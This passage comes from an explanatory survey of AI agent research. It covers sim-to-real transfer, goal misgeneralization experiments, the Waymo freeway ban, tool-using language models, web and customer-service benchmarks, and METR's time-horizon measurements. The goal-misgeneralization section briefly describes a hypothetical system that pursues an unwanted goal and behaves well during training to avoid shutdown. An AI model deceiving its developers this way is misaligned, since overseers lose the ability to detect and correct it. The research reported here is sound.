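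This phase produces a list of action sequences that work only if the game responds exactly the same way every time. A second phase therefore trains a neural network to choose an action in any state it encounters. A follow-up paper, *First return, then explore* (2020), is named after the method's basic pattern.

Returning to an earlier state is easy when the whole state of the world can be saved to a file. A language model's written reasoning is also easy to restore. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) adapts the idea by restarting a model's reasoning at the points where the model was least certain what to write next. Branching audits of language models restart recorded runs in a similar way. This doesn't work for a robot that has dropped a glass, because the physical world has no saved state to restore.

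### Making reality one more variation

A policy trained in a simulator has to work in the real world despite the simulator's errors. Roboticists call the difference between simulation and the real world the reality gap. Tobin and colleagues list some of its causes: parts that bend, play in the gears, wear, the behaviour of fluids, and simulated camera images that lack the richness and noise of real ones.

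Tobin and colleagues used domain randomization, a method that makes a crude simulator extremely varied instead of more realistic. They trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. In each training image, a program randomly chose the colours and patterns of every surface, the lights, the camera position, and up to ten distracting objects. Most of these scenes looked nothing like a real room. They hypothesized that with enough variation in training, a real table would be just another variation for the network.

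On 480 photographs of real objects in eight shapes, the network's average error was about 1.5 cm, although it had never trained on a real photograph of the task. Its error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so some of the gap between simulation and reality remained. The network was still accurate enough to guide a robot in grasping objects on a cluttered table.

OpenAI applied the method to a five-fingered robot hand. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), the task was to turn a block to a required orientation. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) moved on to a much harder object in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. An existing program worked out which faces to turn, and the learned policy had to carry out the turns without dropping the cube. For training, the researchers developed automatic domain randomization, an algorithm that keeps widening the range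 of simulated conditions so that the environments get steadily harder. The policy also had a memory, and they found clear signs that it learned during a run, which would let it adjust to the particular hand it was controlling.

Domain randomization relies on reality falling within the randomized range, which engineers can't confirm from inside the simulator. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that they usually begin by building a simulator close to the real system and calibrating it, so that the variations around it can cover the real one. When OpenAI sent the same commands to its real and simulated robot hands, the finger joints moved visibly differently. The team therefore added simulated tendons and pulleys and tuned the model against recordings of the real hand, and performance improved significantly.

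The range also covers only the properties that somebody chose to vary, and may leave out one that matters. Tobin and colleagues kept the table height fixed, so their network was not trained to locate objects on a taller table. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates changes in the starting position, in how the world responds to actions, in the rewards, in what the agent observes, and in how the software turns the policy's outputs into actions. Random textures cover only changes in what the agent observes.

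### The agent that ran past the coin

This happened in CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. A program generates as many levels as a researcher wants. The character starts at the far left, the coin lies at the far right, and the obstacles and enemies between them kill the character on contact. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

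Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end beside a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

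The reward had been correct throughout, since the agents had earned points only for getting the coin. But in every training level, getting the coin and going right led to the same place, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

The behaviour would also fit a goal of reaching the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it carried on through it. The critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides the policy during training, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to those values. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

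When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, agents went for the coin far more often at test time, and larger percentages increased this further. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident. Agents trained with a fixed coin hit it slightly more often than that, so they didn't ignore the coin entirely.

Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They found that agents trained with the coin in a fixed position scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. Varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough to make agents find it anywhere in a level.

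The fix isn't always so easy. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. These agents kept heading for the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, and they stopped relying on location only when the cheese could appear across quite a large region in training. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted them to seek lines or yellow objects, which the training didn't specify.

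Adding variety also requires knowing what to vary. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another approach, in which an agent kept learning on the test levels without reward information and learned to go for the coin. This removes the need for rewards in the new situations, but the developer still has to know about those situations in time to let the agent practise in them.

### When a wrong goal counts as a goal

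Running right could be a habit rather than a goal, so both teams needed a definition. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$. Either the policy is pursuing some reward function $R$, or it is following some fixed rule $d$ that has no goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $\eta$ is the weight each candidate gets in advance. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the test reward is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In constructed examples in a small gridworld, the calculated probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for a policy that walked to the goal's old position and about 7% for one that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

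Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that applies to any learning system. In the new setting, the model must still be able to achieve the intended goal, at least after a little tuning, but its behaviour must fit some other goal instead. The definition doesn't require the model to want anything or to represent a goal internally.

The researchers' best example is an agent that they hadn't designed to fail. It moved through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it wasn't given. It received a reward for visiting the right sphere next and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the bot.

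Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent navigated the obstacles well but followed the anti-expert from one penalty to the next, doing far worse than if it had moved at random. It could observe its past rewards, so it had the information to detect the problem. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of skill.

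Another of their examples bears directly on long tasks. In a gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but a monster that hits a shielded agent disappears along with the shield. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, when monsters are almost always present and shields are worth collecting, and then ran it for 200 steps. The agent often destroyed all the monsters, which put it in a situation it had rarely encountered in training, and it went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

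Language models can show the same pattern without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples in which the model asks the user for two unknown values and then evaluates an expression. When they then asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was.

### Is this just underspecification?

Machine-learning researchers already called the general problem underspecification. A task is underspecified when several rules fit the training data equally well, so the data can't determine which one the system will learn. Image classifiers offer many examples. Shah and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and another classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. One could say that the CoinRun agent relied on the right-hand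 end of the level in the same way, and that calling this a "goal" makes it sound more dramatic without explaining anything further.

This account of the cause seems correct, and both teams largely accept it. Langosco and colleagues write that their CoinRun and maze environments are underspecified, and Shah and colleagues classify goal misgeneralization as one kind of robustness failure. They also concede that the concept can't be used to predict whether training will produce the intended goal or another one.

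They argue for a separate name because an agent that breaks down usually achieves little, while a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than one that does nothing. With the anti-expert, standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, but skilfully following it led to a large negative total.

The usual remedies may also backfire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. A better model of the world normally makes the agent more reliable in new situations, but if its model of reward is wrong, the agent becomes better at reaching the wrong outcome. For example, a delivery robot with the wrong address would reach that address more reliably with a better map.

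Shah and colleagues extend this to much more capable systems. A system that pursued an unwanted goal, and knew that its developers would shut it down for misbehaving, could behave exactly like a well-intentioned one throughout training. Shah and colleagues call their detailed story of such a system speculative and unlikely to happen as written.

The argument about consequences is persuasive for agents that can do a lot of damage through skill. It is weaker as a general ranking, because incompetence can be catastrophic too, as with the overloaded power grid. The experiments also give little evidence of how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it, and they call for research on how often changing a feature that was fixed during training leads to a wrong goal.

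### Waymo's freeway suspension

Real incidents are harder to classify than those in games. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". An engineering director at the company said that construction and police activity can also differ on freeways, and that higher speeds make collisions more severe.

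In April and May 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. It returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

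On November 5, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then suspended freeway rides in every market where it offered them. Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

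The cause could be more than one kind of failure. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the June recall filing, which attributes the earlier incidents to cars "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognize the construction zone, or to both. Failing to recognize the zone would be a loss of skill or a misjudged situation. Giving too much weight to other hazards looks more like a wrong priority, although it might equally be a rule that engineers set badly rather than one the system learned. By November, Waymo knew about the problem with construction zones and had changed its software, but the cars still entered another closure.

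Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), says that autonomous vehicles remain safer than human drivers but often can't understand context.

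The crash record and the ban are compatible because a crash rate averages over all miles driven, and most of those miles contain no closed lanes or police traffic breaks. A car that drives past a row of cones and hits nobody also adds nothing to the crash count, even if workers were standing behind the cones. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

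## Language models are given tools (2022–2024)

Unlike the agents that ran past the coin, which learned only by playing, language models start out trained on a large amount of text and with no experience of acting. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers gave them tools and built imitation websites and shops to test how well this worked.

### Thought, action, observation

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed that a language model could act with no extra training. The researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. Each example mixes written thoughts with actions, such as a Wikipedia search, and the resulting observations. A thought has no effect outside the model, but it stays in the context and so influences what the model writes next.

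One of these handwritten examples asks for the elevation of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) Slightly shortened, it goes like this:

1. The first thought is a plan: find the area, then find its elevation. The action is a search for "Colorado orogeny", which returns a sentence about mountain building in and around Colorado.
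2. The second thought is that this passage doesn't mention the eastern sector. The action looks up "eastern sector" on the same page, and the observation is that it extends into the High Plains.
3. A search for "High Plains" returns a notice that the name refers to two different regions.
4. A search for "High Plains (United States)" returns the elevation, which rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
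5. The last action submits this answer.

On questions like this one, ReAct answered 27% correctly, compared with 29% for reasoning without tools. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures and found made-up facts or reasoning in 56% of those from reasoning without tools and in none of ReAct's. But ReAct made more reasoning errors and sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

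The gains were much larger on tasks that required many actions. In the household simulation ALFWorld, ReAct used two examples per prompt and completed 71% of tasks with its best prompt and 57% on average. The same model without thoughts completed 45% at best. BUTLER, which was trained to imitate 100,000 expert demonstrations per task type, completed 37%. On the shopping test WebShop, ReAct succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 29% for agents trained on about a thousand human demonstrations and 60% for human experts.

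It is less clear how much the thoughts contributed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the ALFWorld results to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the test tasks, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, affected performance. The thoughts can still affect individual runs. In one ALFWorld run that had been failing, the agent completed the task after a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, describe the ReAct loop as the dominant scaffold behind most current agents.

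### Training a model to call tools

ReAct's prompts listed the model's tools and showed how to use them. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead trained a model to decide when a tool would help. The model was GPT-J, with 6.7 billion parameters, and it had five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. The training data was ordinary web text, to which the model itself added tool calls. In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", for example, a calculator call could go just before "29%".

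1. After seeing a few examples, the model proposes places in the text for a tool call, and writes the calls. Just before "29%", it might ask the calculator for 400 / 1400.
2. Software runs the call and gets 0.29.
3. The software keeps the call only if the result makes the next words easier to predict.
4. The researchers train the model on the text with the surviving calls included.

Step 3 compares two prediction losses, which are lower when the model gives the actual next words a higher probability. $L^+$ is the loss when the model sees the call and its result. $L^-$ is the loss without the result, either with no call at all or with the bare call, whichever is lower. The call stays if

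$$L^- - L^+ \ge \tau_f,$$

where $\tau_f$ is a threshold that the researchers set. When the trained model is in use and writes a call, the software pauses it, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue.

Toolformer correctly answered 29% to 44% of the questions in three sets of mathematical word problems. It scored 6% to 15% with tool calls switched off, and GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger, scored 10% to 20%. In a separate test of models of different sizes, only those with at least around 775 million parameters made good use of tools.

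Schick and colleagues note that the model couldn't use one tool's output as another's input, because the training examples contained only independent calls. It also couldn't refine a search that had returned nothing useful. More important for safety, the training couldn't teach the model what happens after a call that changes something, because all five tools only return information and the training rewarded a call for helping to predict a sentence that a person had already written.

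### Knowledge without practice

Pretraining gave these agents general knowledge that simulator-trained agents lacked. An agent looking for a desk lamp in ALFWorld does better if it checks the desks, shelves and dressers first. BUTLER had to learn this from demonstrations, whereas PaLM's pretraining text had in effect covered it many times. Pretraining also let a model follow a new written instruction after one or two examples, while the agents in the lava world had to learn from scratch what every cell did.

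It didn't give them practice with the consequences of their own actions, so they were much like the learner that has only seen recordings of a good driver. ReAct's failures are consistent with this. Searches that returned nothing useful accounted for 23% of them, and the model had trouble recovering and reformulating its plan afterwards.

Yao and colleagues also trained smaller models on 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in a correct answer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 62-billion-parameter model that was only prompted. But the method discards failed runs, so unlike DAgger it provides no corrections for the states in which the model went wrong.

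None of these early agents could do much damage. The ReAct agent couldn't edit Wikipedia, and WebShop had no real goods to sell.

### Working copies of websites

Researchers who wanted to test agents on more realistic tasks had good reasons to avoid live websites, which change without warning and often block automated visitors. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) therefore provides working copies of four kinds of site, filled with data from real sites: an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a system for managing a shop's content. Researchers run the copies on their own machines and can use a script to reset them to exactly the same starting state.

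The benchmark has 812 tasks. In one, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan an efficient route between them on a map, and write the route into a file on the code-hosting site. When the agent has to answer a question, the checker compares its answer with a reference answer. For tasks that involve changing a site, a program inspects the site afterward. For example, if the agent has to post a question about needing a car in New York, the program finds the latest post and checks that it is in the right forum and contains the right words.

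This lets an agent reach the goal by any route, an improvement on earlier tests that compared its actions with a reference list. However, the program checks only whether the agent did what the task asked, so an agent that posted the question and also deleted somebody else's post could still pass.

The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.4% of the tasks, while five computer science students completed 78.2% of a sample of them. When the prompt told GPT-4 to stop if a task was impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Removing that instruction raised its overall success rate from 11.7% to 14.4%, but the share of impossible tasks it recognized fell from 78% to 44%.

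Scores then rose quickly. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a specialized system that reached 61.7% in 2025. On OSWorld, a similar test that uses a full desktop computer, an agent system had slightly exceeded the human score of 72.4% by February 2026, although it needed ten attempts per task.

### A simulated customer with a hidden brief

A WebArena agent receives its whole task at the start, but real customers explain what they want bit by bit, and often want something the rules don't allow. Shunyu Yao, the first author of *ReAct*, later led the work on τ-bench, which includes the shop with the water bottle and an airline with more complicated rules.

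GPT-4 plays the customer, following written instructions that the agent never sees. In one example, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the shop allows only one of these, she wants whichever saves the most money. The instructions also describe her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent has the shop's policy document and tools, and has to find out the rest by asking.

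Comparing the final database with a correct one works only if there is a single correct result. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote each brief so that only one outcome would satisfy both the customer and the policy. They ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and looked for mistakes in the tasks it rarely or never solved. Because the whole database has to match, this test also catches extra changes, which WebArena's checks can miss.

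In 2024, GPT-4o was the best model tested, completing 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues then removed the policy document to see how much the agents relied on it. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks, but only from 61% to 57% on the shop tasks. The agent had therefore mostly used common sense to complete the shop tasks, so its score on them was weak evidence that it would follow unusual rules.

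The simulated customer makes mistakes too. In one run, it accepted the lamp that the agent recommended without checking for the features it had requested. Yao and colleagues reasonably respond that real customers make such mistakes too and that agents should be able to cope. But these mistakes also make an agent's score depend partly on which model plays the customer.

A later version, τ²-bench, also gives the customer tools. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), it adds 114 telecom tasks in which both the agent and the customer can act, as in technical support, where the agent may have to talk a customer through a phone's settings. *J-tau* (2026) reports that even after revisions, some tasks are unsolvable or have no single correct result, and that the benchmark's way of combining scores overestimates some models. Small differences between high scores are therefore hard to interpret.

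### One success, or eight in a row

τ-bench also introduced a measure of consistency. Programmers already used pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a task succeeds. Yao and colleagues added pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k.$$

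If an agent has a $p = 0.9$ chance of succeeding on each of $k = 8$ independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once is $1 - 0.1^8$, or 99.999999%, and the chance that it succeeds every time is $0.9^8$, or about 43%.

To estimate these numbers for a real agent, researchers run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and average over tasks:

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

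The first fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes, and the second is the share that contain only failures.

The right measure depends on whether someone can discard the bad attempts. A programmer with good automatic tests can generate eight programs and keep one that passes, so pass@k is the relevant number. A shop needs every customer conversation to go well, which pass^k measures, because it can't serve a customer eight times and keep the best conversation. The Princeton reliability metrics of 2026 develop this distinction between average success and consistency.

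GPT-4o's success rate in the shop was 61% on a single attempt, but below 25% when it had to complete the same task in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%, since $0.61^8 \approx 0.02$. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. A company could run each type of request many times before launch and send the unreliable types to a person.

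### When a language model plays the tools

WebArena and τ-bench both required a lot of programming, because somebody had to build every site, database and tool. In 2023, Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, which uses a second language model to write the output of each tool call instead of running real software. Yao and colleagues describe ToolEmu as meant to expose safety risks that arise when agents use tools incorrectly. The agent gets all its information in one initial instruction, so it doesn't converse with a customer.

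A safety researcher could test an agent with access to a bank account by describing the banking tools in words, without building them or risking any money. Rare situations are also easy to set up, since the researcher only has to describe them. Petri, an auditing tool from 2025, uses simulated tools for similar reasons.

A language model that emulates a tool has no database behind it, so it might report one balance now and a different one ten steps later, or accept a payment that a real bank would reject. An agent's mistake in such a test might be a response to an error that real software would never make. When an agent takes a harmful action in an emulated test, somebody has to check whether the same sequence could happen with real tools.

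### Trying several actions before choosing one

An environment that can be reset is useful for more than testing. It also lets an agent try something, see how it turns out, and go back if the result is bad. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, did this on WebArena and on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark that involves images:

1. At the current page, the agent proposes up to five different actions.
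2. The software carries out each one and adds the resulting pages to a list.
3. It goes to the most promising page on the list. A language model looks at the screenshots so far and estimates whether the task is complete, on track or failing.
4. The agent proposes new actions from there, and the process repeats.
5. When a page scores high enough, or after 20 pages, the agent commits to the best path found.

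Like Go-Explore, the software returns to an earlier page by resetting the site and replaying the actions that led there, but it uses a language model to choose actions instead of choosing them at random.

Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, but it can require up to 20 times as many calls to the model. On a subset of 200 tasks, the success rate was 24.5% without search and 37.0% with it. The rate with search rose to 43.5% when the benchmark's own checker replaced the language model's estimates, and fell to 28.5% when the search used a single estimate instead of an average of 20. Most of the benefit therefore depended on judging the pages well.

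Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unsuitable for actions such as placing an order, which a reset can't undo on a real site. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) tries to deal with this by putting off risky actions, such as pressing most kinds of button, until it has explored safer ones. Before returning to an earlier page, it tries the steps in a separate browser tab and abandons the return if anything looks different. Once an action has permanently changed the site, the system discards every earlier page and starts a new search from the current one.

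WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's tasks with GPT-4o. In a smaller test of 155 tasks, adding basic tree search to an already good agent reduced its success rate from 54.8% to 51.6%, a difference of five tasks. With all its safeguards, the system reached 60.0%. The sample is small, but the results suggest that search helps web agents only if they can backtrack reliably.

The system isn't very good at predicting which actions will make permanent changes. Only about 37% of the actions it flagged as risky changed anything permanently. A second check examines the network traffic and is more accurate. Because it runs after the action, it can't prevent the change, but it can stop the agent from relying on outdated pages.

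### Many attempts and one judge

A simpler approach is to let several agents do the whole task separately and keep the best result. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, used this approach to match the human score on OSWorld. For each attempt, a language model compares the screenshots before and after every action and writes a short account of what changed. A second model compares all the accounts and picks one attempt.

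With ten attempts by GPT-5, this raised the success rate from 62.6% to 69.9%. Five attempts each by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 72.6%, compared with 72.4% for people. Each attempt cost about 72 cents, or more than seven dollars per task for ten. The people in the comparison didn't get ten attempts, so the result shows what the system can do with repeated access to the same starting point, not how reliable one run is.

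The judge was the limiting factor. When each of these two models made two attempts, at least one attempt succeeded on 79.1% of tasks, but the judge chose a correct one on only 71.6%. With one attempt from each of four different models, at least one succeeded on 80.5% of tasks, but the judge chose correctly on only 68.4%.

Some of the judge's errors came from missing small visual details, such as a minus sign. Others came from a preference for runs with a lot of visible activity. The judge sometimes chose an agent that clicked through many screens and spoiled the result over one that finished the job in a single step with a program, because the first left a more detailed record. On the 159 tasks where the attempts had mixed results, the judge's accuracy was 78.4% according to the benchmark's scripts and 92.8% according to people, because the scripts accept only one solution.

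Albayaydh and colleagues describe the same problem in a study of ten agents. Extra attempts didn't reliably improve results, partly because the agents couldn't tell which attempt had succeeded. In *TRACE*, Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026) found that when agents search the web for answers, a majority vote can miss a correct answer that is among the attempts. They trained a small model to choose an answer by looking at the evidence behind each one. With 8 attempts, it came within 0.4 percentage points of a majority vote over 64.

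These methods suit programming well because automatic tests can serve as the judge, though only for what they cover, and a folder of code is easy to restore to an earlier version. Desktop tasks are harder, but copying the whole computer helps. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes a setup in which each candidate action runs in its own copy of the current virtual machine. A judge compares the results, and only the chosen action runs on the main machine.

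Copying a machine copies its files and programs, but not the people and services it connects to over the internet. If an agent sends an email from a copy, the recipient still gets it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that attempts on separate machines can interfere with each other through a shared email account or shopping cart.

When actions are irreversible, extra attempts can increase the risk of harm. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of emailing a confidential file to the wrong person. With ten attempts on live accounts, the chance that at least one sends it is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or nearly 10%. Even a perfect judge would reject that attempt only after the file had been sent.

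## Measuring how long a task agents can finish (2025–2026)

WebArena, OSWorld and τ-bench each give the percentage of tasks that an agent completes. Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare, and a benchmark stops being useful once agents complete nearly all of it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring agents by human working time instead. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing, as estimated from a fitted curve. Most of the researchers work at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models.

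Agents' measured time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A company that wants to leave an agent running unattended overnight also needs to know how long a task the agent can do reliably and whether failure becomes more likely as a run goes on. The time-horizon data is much weaker evidence on these two points than on the overall increase.

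### From human working time to a single number

The method has five steps:

1. Assemble tasks of very different lengths. The original 170 come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every task automatically.
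2. Have people do the tasks. METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, from professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length.
3. Run each agent on each task about eight times, and count each run as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the logarithm of the task's length.
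5. Find the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve in step 4 is

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Solving for $p = 0.8$ gives an 80% horizon of $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, this is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a flatter curve makes it a smaller fraction.

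An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, expressed as the time a person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task much sooner. An agent that runs for 36 hours may be doing something quite easy. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

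The people in step 2 were also new to the work, like a freelancer on the first day of a job. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this unfamiliarity matters on a small set of problems in METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the problems than the code's maintainers did, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. If that range held in general, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to about 40 minutes to two and a half hours of work for a maintainer.

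### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizon was 4 to 6 times shorter but doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days.

Better recovery from mistakes seems to account for some of the growth. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that 12 failed because the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work. Such repetition explained only 2 of 32 failures by o1, an early reasoning model. o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, though its failures were on harder tasks.

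At the start of 2026, METR released a larger suite called Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14 in the old suite. Only 5 of those 31 have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on both suites. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, and for those released since 2024, from 109 to 89.

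Some of that apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2.3 to 3.6 hours, when it tested the model on the new suite with new software, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
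|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.7 hours | 1.0 to 2.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first five rows are METR's estimates from the release of the new suite. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so its current figures may differ. The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with too few failures to put a firm upper limit on the model's ability. David Rein, a METR researcher, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

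In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads the model's 80% horizon off the chart as 4 hours.

METR then had to find harder tasks, and it published the results in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the new tasks are much longer and some call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

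Equal steps on the chart don't necessarily represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for the models than 2-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

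### One half-life per agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that an even simpler curve fits METR's original data about as well. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, so its success rate declines as a radioactive isotope decays:

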